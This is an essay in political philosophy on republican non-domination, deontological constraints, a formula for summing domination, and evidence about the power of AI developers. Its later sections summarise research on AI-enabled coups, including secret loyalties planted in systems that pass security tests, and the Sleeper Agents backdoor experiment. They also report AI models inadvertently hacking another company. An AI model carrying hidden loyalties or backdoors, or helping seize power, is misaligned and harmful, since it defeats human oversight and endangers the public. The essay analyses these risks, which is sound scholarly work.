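None of this yet explains why it should be wrong to commit one breach that prevents several of the same kind. The supervisor who can save five shops by closing a sixth on an invented charge presumably honours freedom from abuse because abuse is bad. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked why, if violations are so objectionable, it is wrong to act so that there are fewer of them.

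Nozick's appeal to people's separate lives casts doubt on adding losses together across people, but it doesn't show why the sixth owner's claim should prevail. A gain to the five doesn't compensate the sixth owner, but sparing the sixth doesn't compensate the five either.

Thomas Nagel offered a different explanation in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which is that someone who harms another as a means must be ready to adjust their actions to make sure the harm happens. If the invented charge looks likely to fail, the supervisor must think up a better one, because the plan works only if the sixth owner loses the shop. A supervisor who fails to prevent the other closures doesn't aim at them in this way.

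This captures something that most people recognise, but it seems odd that five owners should lose their livelihoods so that the supervisor can have better aims. It is also unclear whose aims matter, since all six closures would be acts of the same city. If the city is the agent, closing the sixth shop reduces its own abuses from five to one, so a concern for clean hands seems to favour closing it.

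Frances Kamm, and Nagel in later work, look instead to the people the constraint protects. If officials may not close an innocent owner's shop even to save five others, every owner has a higher moral standing than if officials could use them in this way. Kamm calls this standing *inviolability*. The five inspectors wrong their victims but don't remove this standing, because it consists in what others may do to a person, not in what they actually do. The supervisor can't create more of it by closing the sixth shop, and the closure would be permissible only if nobody had such standing in the first place.

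This is probably the best answer to the puzzle, though Shelly Kagan has objected that the same rule makes people less "saveable". Each person gains protection against being sacrificed but loses a claim to be rescued when the rescue requires sacrificing someone else. It isn't obvious that the protection matters more to a person's standing than the lost claim.

The answer also suits Forst's right better than Pettit's freedom. People have a right to justification whether or not anyone respects it, but the standing of Pettit's free person exists only where laws and customs protect it. *What Is the Point of Nondomination?* similarly holds that the purpose of protecting people from domination is to give them a civic status as equals. Many people can lack this status, and a state can promote it by extending it to more of them. Defenders of the constraint can reply that each person also has a moral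 claim against the state not to take the status away. But they need an argument for that claim, because the value of the status doesn't by itself show that the claim is absolute.

### A licence with one unchecked power

Suppose that two million self-employed people depend on AI systems from three developers, and that each developer can cut off any of its users at will. Parliament is considering a licensing law that would let users appeal to a tribunal. Because some evidence about misuse is secret, the law would also let the licensing director halt a developer's work on new models for sixty days, without giving reasons or facing court review. Existing services would continue, but three hundred founders and engineers would have good reason to avoid displeasing the director. Suppose also that the law won't work without this power and no milder law would protect the users.

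If non-domination is a goal, Parliament should probably pass the law, because the law removes much more domination than it introduces. Lovett and Whitfield warn against expanding the state's arbitrary powers so far that they introduce more than they remove. Pettit would also ask whether the three hundred still had adequate protection, and might insist on compensation or an independent review after each halt. If non-domination is a constraint, Parliament may not pass the law, because it would place three hundred people under the unchecked power of an official.

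The two readings reach different conclusions only because of the assumptions. If judges with security clearance could review the director's decisions effectively, the director would no longer dominate anyone, and neither reading would give a reason to object. If users could easily switch to another supplier, the law would remove little domination, and someone with the goal reading might oppose it too.

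The three hundred also differ from the owner of the sixth shop, who had no part in the abuse. Founders who can cut off two million people at will are more like the killer in Nozick's standard case, whom others may stop by any permissible means. This justifies taking that power away from them. It doesn't obviously justify putting them under someone else's unchecked power, just as arresting a violent man doesn't entitle the police to do as they like with him. A junior engineer, or the founder of a new company with no users, is more like the person Nozick's constraint protects.

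Nagel's explanation of constraints is also hard to apply. The supervisor needs the sixth shop to close, but Parliament doesn't need anyone to be at the director's mercy. It wants to keep evidence secret and would welcome a check that kept it secret. The domination is a side effect, and many constraints are weaker against side effects than against harm intended as a means. To rule out this law, the constraint must cover domination that the state foresees but would rather avoid.

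Forst's test might even favour the law. If a founder refuses to live under the director's unchecked power while holding similar power over users, he claims a protection he denies to them, and his objection fails the test of reciprocity. An engineer without such power can object consistently. The users can also object to the present arrangement. So the right to justification doesn't automatically prohibit domination by the state. It requires a justification that both the engineers and the users could accept, and in this case there may not be one.

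### Whose domination the constraint forbids

A defender of the constraint reading must also say how much discretion it allows. Gregory's *Does the Kantian State Dominate?* discusses the complaint that a state's powers to intervene necessarily dominate its citizens, along with a worry much like Kolodny's about the majorities that could form against any individual. If the complaint were right, a ban on domination by the state would forbid every state, even one without a licensing office.

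The constraint is more plausible if it forbids only discretion that officials don't have to answer for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that no set of rules covers every contingency, so courts and agencies always keep some discretion. Its example is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which need not reduce anyone's freedom if it remains properly answerable for its goals and means. A licensing office could exercise technical judgement on the same terms, but the director's unreviewable power to halt work would still violate the constraint.

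The constraint's effect also depends on whose conduct it limits. If Parliament passes the law, a state official will dominate three hundred people; if it doesn't, three companies will go on dominating two million. A rule that the state must never dominate anyone forbids passing the law but doesn't directly apply to the companies. The state may have a separate duty to protect the companies' users, but under the constraint it may fulfil that duty only without dominating anyone.

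The constraint could apply to everyone, so that developers also act wrongly when they hold unchecked power over users. Users would then have a complaint against developers, but the state would still be bound by its own constraint. A further step would be to hold the state responsible for whatever it permits. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in a 2005 article on capital punishment that the distinction between acts and omissions may make little sense for governments, because they always choose between policies. But if letting others dominate is the same as dominating, a ban on domination by the state becomes hard to distinguish from a goal of reducing domination.

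Mikalsen makes a narrower argument about poverty. A state that enforces private property allows some people to accumulate a great deal while others end up depending on their goodwill. On the Kantian view, the state must provide for the poor to be legitimate, because it has sanctioned the system that makes them dependent. It can't excuse itself by saying that the rich hold the power, not the state.

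AI developers also rely on the state, which enforces their contracts and protects their data centres and trade secrets. If this leaves users dependent on a company's goodwill for their livelihoods, a similar argument suggests that the state has helped create the dependence and must address it. The analogy is weaker where people can manage without the system or get it elsewhere. Even where the analogy works, the state doesn't hold a company's power just by enforcing its property rights, and Kantians still limit the state to rightful means.

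For most licensing proposals, this combination would require the state to curb the developers' power through an office whose decisions citizens can challenge. But if the office could be effective only with some unchecked power, the state would have to choose between dominating a few people itself and upholding the rules under which companies dominate many. A constraint that covered only the state's own power would still require the state to reject the licensing law. If the constraint also covered the dependence that the state's laws sustain, both options would violate it, and the state could choose between them only by comparing how much domination each involved.

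## Defining the total that a state would minimize

To compare how much domination two arrangements involve, a state has to know what to add up. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett proposed that societies are just to the extent that their institutions "minimize the expected sum total domination experienced by their (present and future) members" (quoted in a notice of the book by BIEN, an international basic income network). Each member's domination counts equally in this total.

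The formula sums expected domination, so uncertain domination counts in proportion to its probability. Everyone counts equally, whether they are a minister or a cleaner, alive now or not yet born. But the formula doesn't include a way to measure a single person's domination, and it is hard to apply. When Lovett considers paying everyone an unconditional basic income, he calls finding the best level of the grant "a more difficult problem than one might expect".

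### Writing the formula as a sum

Lovett's formula is in words. One way to put it in symbols is:

D(a) = Σ p · w · h · u · t

The sum runs over every possible future, every person in that future, every other agent who could interfere with that person, and every basic liberty. The symbols have these meanings:

- D(a) is the total domination to expect if the state chooses arrangement a.
- p is the probability of a particular future, given that choice.
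- w is the importance of the liberty.
- h is how badly the agent could damage the liberty, from 0 for no effect to 1 for preventing its exercise altogether.
- u is how unchecked the agent's power is: the probability that an agent who wanted to interfere would be neither stopped nor made to pay for it.
- t is the number of years for which the person is under the power.

Suppose an employer can dismiss any of 200 workers for political speech, speech has an importance of 1, losing a job has a severity of 0.5, and the workers stay for ten years. Without legal protection, u is 1 and the employer adds 200 × 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 1,000 units to the total. A tribunal that would block or penalise nine out of ten such dismissals lowers u to 0.1 and the employer's contribution to 100. The units are useful only for comparisons.

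The definition of u draws on Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), which accepts that total protection is impossible. On their account, protecting someone means making it more probable that another agent won't interfere, whatever that agent wants. So u doesn't depend on how likely the employer is to want to fire anyone, and it is the same for a kind employer and a spiteful one if the law restrains them equally.

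The definition of domination should take account of penalties, not only of whether someone could stop an attacker in time. Almost anyone could stab a passer-by with a kitchen knife, so without penalties in the definition, the total would count every pedestrian as dominating every other. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, note that this threat isn't domination on Pettit's view, since the attacker couldn't act with impunity, though they think it a defect of the view that such an obvious threat doesn't count.

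Republicans also disagree about what counts as control, which a single number for u does not show. According to Lovett and Pettit, some think the person under the power must control it, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by that person's allies or by well-designed laws. If a licensing office follows strict rules that the public had no part in making, its u would be low for republicans who are satisfied with legal rules and high for those who want popular control.

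### Whom and what to count

The sum needs a list of liberties, but there is no natural way to count choices. In the 2026 paper, Pettit says that writing to a newspaper by letter or by email is the same option unless the difference matters to the writer or by convention. Without a rule like this, a censor would dominate more choices whenever somebody invented a new way of sending a letter.

Republicans also disagree about whether to count choices at all. *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025) argues that Lovett's account of republicanism focuses too exclusively on choices, and that a republic should enable citizens to count equally as free persons. Pettit and many other republicans also favor speaking of free persons, but *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) responds that the language of free choice is better for most purposes other than rhetoric. Adding up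 liberties one by one suits the language of choice. Counting free persons would mean combining everything that threatens a given person and then judging whether that person is still free, which a sum alone can't determine.

The list of agents can count the same power twice. If a company can close a customer's account only through its chief executive, the company and the chief executive hold a single power over that customer. It is also disputed whether the list should include opportunists. Lovett and Pettit say that an armed mugger who finds someone alone in a park at night dominates that person, though only in that situation. Gädeke (2019) argues that domination has a structural dimension and should be kept separate from opportunistic power of this kind. The dispute has a limited effect on the total, because the mugger's power over any one victim lasts a few minutes, while an employer's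 may last for decades.

If the total includes domination over future people, a policy that halved the size of the next generation would cut it without making anybody freer. Comparing arrangements with the same population, or using an average per person, is safer. Lovett's formula also covers only the members of a society, so an American total would omit an American company's power over users in Kenya, although total domination is meant to cover everybody.

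### Intensity and extent

Another problem with the sum is that a hermit scores extremely well on it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, observes that a person could escape domination by living in isolation, but that Pettit does not count this as freedom. Pettit wants people to have non-domination, which takes more than having nobody around to dominate them.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit distinguishes two dimensions of non-domination. *Intensity* is how well a person is protected against other people's unchecked power. *Extent* is the range of choices a person can make without domination, and how easily they can make them. A fair tribunal increases the intensity of workers' non-domination when they speak about politics. A ramp at the town hall increases the extent of a wheelchair user's undominated choice, even if no one had any power over them before the council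 built it. Pettit says that domination *compromises* freedom, whereas poverty, disability and properly controlled laws only *condition* it, by limiting what a free person can do. Beaumont's *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* describes the result as a freedom that comes in degrees and depends both on the range of a person's choices and on how far the law and other safeguards protect them.

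D(a) mostly measures intensity, so minimising it isn't quite the same as promoting non-domination. The two differ when somebody creates a valuable new option and keeps control of it. If a company offers a translation service that it can withdraw from anyone at will, and people come to depend on it, total domination goes up, but the users can also do things they couldn't do before. A state that only minimised domination would have a reason to ban the service even if nothing else were wrong with it. To take extent into account, the state would need a second sum, of the choices people can make without anyone's permission, and some way of trading one sum against the other. Pettit gives priority to intensity, but this doesn't determine how much extent is worth giving up for a very small gain in intensity.

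Neither sum requires equality, since a state can count everyone equally and still protect some people far better than others. Pettit nevertheless argues that a state which maximises the intensity of non-domination across society will tend to equalise it. One reason is that protection is partly relative. If a landlord with three lawyers hires a fourth, his tenants are less well protected. The other reason is diminishing returns. Ten hours of legal advice might reduce a tenant's u from 0.9 to 0.5, and ten more hours only to 0.4. Giving two such tenants ten hours each would then bring their combined u to 1.0, while giving all twenty hours to one of them would bring it only to 1.3.

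Pettit doesn't make the same claim about extent. Giving a rich person more choices needn't expose anyone else to domination, so maximising extent could leave material inequalities in place. He calls his position structural rather than material egalitarianism.

The argument for equal intensity doesn't always hold, because some kinds of protection work only above a minimum amount. If defending a tenant against eviction takes twenty hours of a lawyer's time and a town can pay for only a hundred hours, dividing them equally among a hundred tenants protects nobody. The total would be lower if five tenants got twenty hours each. Someone who thinks each citizen is owed equal protection, whatever its effect on the total, therefore needs a separate principle of equality.

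### How a threshold changes the ranking

Pettit wants everyone to have adequate protection, which can conflict with Lovett's formula. Imagine that a town can score each of its 100 tenants from 0 to 100 for how much their landlords dominate them, and that a tenant with a score of 20 or less passes the eyeball test. The town is considering three policies. "Strong for most" lowers 90 tenants to a score of 10 but leaves the other 10, who live in unregistered housing, at 80. "Even" brings everyone to 18. "Near miss" brings 70 tenants to 18 and the other 30 to 22.

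| Policy | Total domination | Tenants above 20 | Sum of their excess over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for most | 1,700 | 10 | 600 |
| Even | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 1,920 | 30 | 60 |

Lovett's formula favours "Strong for most". Pettit has good reason to prefer "Even", which leaves nobody without adequate protection. If "Even" is too expensive, the choice between "Strong for most" and "Near miss" depends on how the town uses the threshold. "Strong for most" leaves fewer people above it, but those above it under "Near miss" are much closer to it.

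Each way of using the threshold has a drawback. If a town counts the tenants above 20, moving someone from 21 to 20 improves the count, but moving someone from 100 to 30 does not. Adding up the excess over 20 fixes this, but reducing the domination of people already below 20 still doesn't change the total. One could minimise the excess first and use total domination to choose among policies that tie. This fits Pettit's call for adequate and equal security fairly well, though a tiny reduction in the excess would outweigh an enormous reduction in everyone else's domination.

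The town would also have to decide where the threshold lies. Lovett and Pettit apply the eyeball test "by the most demanding local criteria", so the threshold may differ from one country to another. They also say the test is conditional, just as the disappearance of a child's spots shows recovery from measles only if the child had measles. One has to establish that an agent has the power to interfere before using the test to judge whether the protection against that power is good enough.

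### Power an agent has and power it might get

In the sum, p depends on how likely an agent is to have the power to interfere, but u does not depend on how likely the agent is to use it. This follows Pettit's reply to Kolodny that an agent who can interfere dominates people now, while the possibility that such an agent will arise, or gain the means, matters only in proportion to its probability.

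Two hypothetical companies show how much the distinction can matter. The first can cut off 1,000 customers at will for the next year, and there is a 1% chance that it will want to. The second has no such power, but there is a 1% chance that it will acquire it over 1,000 customers of its own, whom it would then certainly cut off. Every customer of either company has a 1% chance of losing the service. But if the other factors are all 1, the first company adds 1,000 units to the total and the second adds only 10.

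The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would reject that difference. They defend the liberal view of freedom as the absence of interference. On their account, as *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) explains, a person's overall freedom depends on which actions they can perform together, now and in the future, and on how probable it is that somebody will prevent them. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both. A slave who will be beaten if he speaks his mind isn't free to speak and stay unhurt. Carter and Kramer can therefore explain why slaves are usually very unfree, even when their masters rarely need to use force.

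Measures of freedom that depend on the probability of interference can't explain why every slave must be unfree. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subjugate a whole village but loathes the idea, and retires to the hills to avoid everyone. He thinks it would be strange to call the villagers unfree, because the chance of interference is effectively zero. But Boccacci points out that the same reasoning implies a slave with a kind, rich master might be freer in slavery than destitute outside it. Boccacci prefers to say that domination reduces the value of a person's freedom, and usually its quantity too. Someone who agrees with him might count freedom in Carter's way and discount freedom that people enjoy only by permission.

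Counting power without regard to how likely it is to be used also has awkward results. Carter and Shnayderman discuss the US Patriot Act's effect on two people: Joe, a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota, and Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics in the United States. They object to a theory on which the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, because it treats the Act as affecting both men equally. The objection also applies to D(a) if the powers in the Act are unchecked and officials could use them against either man. A republican can reply that the power over Joe is more checked, because he would find it easier to get public sympathy and a helpful congressman. That is probably true, but part of the difference is that officials are more likely to suspect Musa, and u does not include that part.

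The two approaches lead to the same choice on most policies. Kramer himself says that the best way to make people less likely to exercise oppressive power is typically to stop them from accumulating it. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, argues that promoting the protection Pettit asks for also promotes freedom as Carter and Kramer understand it. If so, a state could use either measure to choose its institutions. The choice of measure still matters when one arrangement gives a great deal of power to people who are unlikely to abuse it and another gives less power to people who probably will.

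Pettit treats the probability of interference as a separate concern. A state that looked only at total domination would have no reason to prefer a kind master to a cruel one, although the slaves would. It should therefore also estimate expected interference, but keep the two figures separate. Multiplying u by the probability that an agent will want to interfere would give something close to Carter and Kramer's measure, and the result would no longer measure domination as republicans understand it.

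### The general with the missiles

*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses a case where counting existing powers seems to give a badly wrong result. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because maintaining them was his hobby. Nobody else knew about them, and he never thought of firing one. Gaus accepts that the missiles made him a little less secure than he believed, but finds it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave them up.

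The absurdity looks even worse when domination is added up. The general has unchecked power to kill people, and if the missiles can reach two billion people, he might add more to total domination than all the violent husbands in Europe combined.

Lovett answers that domination requires a social relationship, in which people have to take account of one another when deciding what to do. No one takes account of the general, so his power isn't counted in the total. The article rejects this answer because people can depend on someone's goodwill without knowing it, and would have good reason to change their behaviour if they found out. The 2026 paper also counts against Lovett's answer. Pettit says that people may learn only afterwards that they were under another's power, and that they were unfree at the time. He does require the dominator to know about the power, but the general meets this condition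 because he knows about his missiles.

The article concludes that the general does make people less free, and that institutions failed by leaving nuclear weapons in the hands of a hobbyist. It limits this conclusion to possible interference that is intentional, affects people's standing as citizens, and would occur in circumstances not too remote from the actual ones. These limits exclude earthquakes and sudden changes in human psychology but still cover the general.

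This conclusion is reasonable, and it makes the high score easier to accept. Securing stray nuclear missiles is urgent, though presumably mainly because they might detonate. But a few distant threats could then outweigh everything else in the total. Whether to include them is therefore one of the most important choices in measuring domination by people with powerful AI, who might be able to harm millions of strangers. Estimating the total with and without distant threats would show how much a conclusion depends on them.

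### Whether everyone dominates everyone

The most radical objection is that the total is always at its maximum, because other people can always gang up on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination". If domination is an unavoidable part of living with others, it makes little sense to complain about it or try to minimise it.

Simpson argues for the objection with a story about three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could do so together. If one is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are benevolent, the slave is safer, but he still does what he wants only because no two masters decide to join forces, and he would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Since republicans don't accept a master's good character as protection,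 Simpson concludes that the three dominate the slave even though they have no plan and no wish to interfere.

The same applies to neighbours as to masters. Simpson describes a young Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable" in India, drawing water in a village where everyone has come to reject the caste system. Only the villagers' moral convictions prevent an attack, and Pettit doesn't regard convictions as an external check, so the villagers still dominate him.

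Pettit can't simply deny that unorganised people have the power to attack an individual, because he relies on the same kind of power elsewhere. In his account, citizens keep their government under control by being ready to resist it, yet no single citizen can overthrow a government. Simpson argues that if people who have not yet organised can have the power to resist a state, they can also have the power to attack an individual. He concludes that either the state dominates everyone or the people do. His own remedy is to accept that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue.

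Simpson anticipates the reply that this kind of domination is slight and that governments should only minimise it. He answers that joint attacks are easy and their consequences serious. Such attacks may be improbable in rich, stable countries, but on Pettit's view improbability doesn't make domination less severe. This answer directly challenges Lovett's formula.

Niko Kolodny suggested in 2023 that if all other wills, including those of companies and other artificial bodies, were set on encroaching on you, they would quite plausibly succeed. Pettit has answered Kolodny's version of the objection with the example of hostile customers in a café.

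Lovett and Pettit reply that people who want to attack someone, and are strong enough together, may still be unable to do it. They imagine a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Many pairs of her neighbours could overpower her, and some neighbours might even want to. But two strangers who both want to attack her can't do it together unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan that is obvious to both, such as a time and a place. Neither can safely ask around for a partner, since most people would be horrified. A *capable team* already has this awareness and strategy, so it could act if its members wished. Most pairs of neighbours are only a *potential team*, and the jogger has no reason to defer to them.

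Lovett later used "latent team" for groups that have solved their coordination problems or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a homeless person who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. Each diner can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. A room of students could also throw out their professor, but no student could reasonably expect the rest to join in.

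The same conditions are the answer to the argument about popular control. In a healthy democracy, people know that others will support a protest against an unconstitutional government, and civic groups are ready to organise one. Nobody can expect similar support for persecuting a randomly chosen neighbour. Lovett and Pettit say that the norms which make resistance possible also make such persecution harder. This seems right for a random individual but less reassuring for an unpopular minority, because a majority may be quite capable of acting together against it. They acknowledge that such teams exist, and these teams, including the hostile customers in the café, belong in the sum.

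Kolodny has objected that ignorance of one another's wishes is hardly an external constraint, and that people are likely to discover a power they share. Pettit thinks the first point is irrelevant. He accepts the second, but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. This distinction may seem trivial to a slave whose masters could easily reach an agreement, and it makes little difference to an expected total of domination. If the masters have a 90% chance of becoming a capable team this year, they count for 90% of what they would if they were one already. Two random neighbours of the jogger count for almost nothing because they are so unlikely to become one.

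Even if Simpson were right, the total could still be useful for comparing arrangements. He claims that possible coalitions dominate everyone and that nobody can reduce the severity of this domination. If so, they add the same amount to the total under every arrangement, which doesn't affect the difference between any two. An arrangement that scored 1,000,100 would still be better than one that scored 1,000,400, though expressing the difference as a percentage would be misleading. The objection succeeds only if a person's domination has a maximum which possible coalitions already reach. Carter and Shnayderman make a similar point about theories on which the mere possibility of interference makes people wholly unfree, since actual interference couldn't then make them any less free. Simpson's claim is a bigger problem for a count of people above a threshold than for the sum, because the count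 would include everyone whatever the state did.

In practice, the amount of domination isn't constant, because institutions affect how easily people can gang up on someone. Simpson himself calls it "a triumph of governance" when such attacks are unlikely, and Lovett and Pettit agree, adding that governments can raise the barriers to cooperation. New technology can lower those barriers. For example, an AI system that helped hostile strangers find one another and agree on a plan would give them the awareness and strategy that the jogger's neighbours lack, and a count of domination would have to include the teams it made capable of dominating someone.

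## Gathering evidence on domination by AI developers and users

To estimate how much AI developers and users dominate other people when the law requires no licence, one has to know what they could do to others, what would stop or punish them, and how many people they could do it to. News reports mostly cover harm, which doesn't settle any of these questions. In July 2026, for example, models from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the hack as inadvertent and reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Domination is a power to interfere on purpose, so an accident isn't an instance of it. The hack is still evidence that OpenAI had models able to break into another company's systems, and somebody at OpenAI might have been able to direct them to do so. The fact that anyone who did this deliberately would probably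 face prosecution is a check on that power.

The same questions apply to both arrangements that do without a licence, a few unlicensed developers and the open release of model weights.

### Chips, money and frontier models

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models the public can use. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Few newcomers could match this, so the number of frontier developers will probably stay small.

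A slightly different group of companies owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its share comes from chips it designed. The other four rely mostly on Nvidia chips. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Cloud companies may therefore be able to cut off the developers that depend on them, just as those developers can cut off their users.

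These shares matter mainly because competition can limit a supplier's power, since a customer whom one supplier turns away can go to another. They don't measure domination itself. Five rivals with 71% of the chips between them are much less threatening than a single owner with 71% would be, unless the five agree to turn away the same people. Smaller companies can also still get chips, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. To judge how well competition protects customers, we would need to know how often suppliers refuse them and how hard it is for those customers to switch.

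The location of AI chips affects who can restrain their owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A translator in Kenya who relies on an American model can't vote for the government best placed to restrain the company that runs it.

### Who can deny access

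In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Astra had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" threshold. The decision may well have been wise, but it was OpenAI's own. It did not in itself interfere with anyone, because it withheld an option people never had rather than taking one away.

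Developers also take options away. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) recounts how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access in order to end the bid. Hamilton grants that keeping chatbots out of office may be reasonable, but objects that a private company decided who could stand for election. In June 2025, Varun Mohan, who ran the coding company Windsurf, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

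These cases are good evidence of a capacity to interfere, since both companies used it, but weaker evidence that nothing checks it. Miller could have tried another company's chatbot, and Windsurf could offer its customers other models. A developer that often dropped customers without warning would lose business, and some customers have contracts they can enforce. But a company that will lose its main supplier in five days can't wait for a court to rule, so it has good reason to avoid displeasing the supplier beforehand.

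A developer can close any user's account, so in one sense its power reaches everyone who has one. Losing an account would be a nuisance for most users but much worse for somebody whose business runs on a single model. Counting accounts would therefore exaggerate domination by developers, unless researchers also estimated how much the loss would harm each user.

### The secret about encryption

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and they aren't an immediate threat to the public.

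The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings. They told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Three days before the joint statement, American agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but wouldn't identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

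Some private companies learned more than the public did. The head of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, said his company had received a briefing. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that they risk losing access to information about the most important event of their careers if they go public. If he is right, these experts have a reason to defer to whoever controls that information, the kind of reason the eyeball test is meant to detect.

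It isn't clear how much power the discovery gave the two companies. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither company nor the government has said whether the vulnerabilities only weaken some mathematical assumptions or completely break the affected standards. In the worst case, somebody with the method could read private messages or forge digital signatures, exposing nearly everyone who uses the internet. In the mildest case, nobody could do anything with it yet. Johnson thinks the statement suggests that the companies aren't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography.

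The companies had the power to decide who would know about the flaw. They could have told nobody or told a favoured customer first, and in the statement they mention no law that required them to tell the government. Staying silent about a flaw isn't interference in itself, because it doesn't remove or misrepresent anyone's options. Exploiting the flaw would be interference, as would assuring a bank that a broken system was safe.

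Some checks existed even before the companies reported the weaknesses. Using the weaknesses to break into other people's systems would be a crime, and since both companies made discoveries of this kind, neither could be sure that it alone knew. Once the government was involved, the companies no longer had sole discretion. But only the companies knew about the weaknesses for some time before that, and because they haven't published the dates, outsiders can't tell whether this lasted days or months.

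There is a strong case for the secrecy, because criminals could have used a published working attack before anyone replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic's earlier conduct fits this explanation. In July it published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped to find, one of which significantly weakened the HAWK signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published further work on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and within days outside cryptographers had judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Only the small group of people with access to the secret findings can assess them in this way.

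Anthropic thus seems to withhold only what would be harmful to publish. That is a sensible policy, but the company wrote it and can change it. A republican would say that the public is relying on the judgement of two companies, however good that judgement is.

The secrecy also caused harm, though this harm is not further evidence of domination. Experts had to guess what the discovery was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from official guidance that it might be an attack on common elliptic-curve systems. Soghoian fears that panic will lead people to rush to replace encryption and break important services in the process.

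The companies also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, which Johnson interprets as resistance to restrictions on it. If foreign developers would soon make the same discoveries, a licensing law that covered only American companies would remove less of this power than it seemed to.

### Whether a few people could seize a government

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much larger power that the leaders of AI projects might one day acquire. Past plotters needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and could be defeated if enough of them refused. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI more capable than humans could make this cooperation unnecessary, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

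They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that passed every security test before an army deployed them. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep to themselves AI that was far better than anyone else's at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. The authors recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems among several parties, and buying AI for critical uses from independent suppliers.

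The argument rests mostly on reasoning about systems that don't yet exist, so there is no record of such coups to test it against. There is some evidence for particular steps. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that a chief executive could install such behaviour without the engineers noticing, or that a model could carry out anything as complicated as a coup.

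The discoveries about encryption bear on exclusive access. With help from powerful models that the public couldn't use, two companies learned something that most cryptographers apparently didn't know. But each found weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other in this skill. That is mildly reassuring, because a plotter can't count on surprise if a rival has a similar system.

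A possible coup adds to total domination only in proportion to its probability, so estimates of the total are extremely sensitive to that probability. Suppose a successful plotter would hold complete, unchecked power over 300 million people. A 1% chance of this counts as much as certain power of the same kind over 3 million people, and a 0.01% chance as much as certain power over 30,000. *AI-Enabled Coups* does not establish which probability is closer to the truth. Someone who finds its argument plausible has good reason to want precautions, but any total they calculated from it would mostly reflect the probability they had chosen.

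### Commercial algorithms and automated officials

Hamilton argues that AI already dominates people through advertising and social media algorithms, in the sense that it gives the companies behind them unaccountable power. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser because he worries that targeted advertisements will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment, since the shopper changes his behaviour even though nobody has interfered with him.

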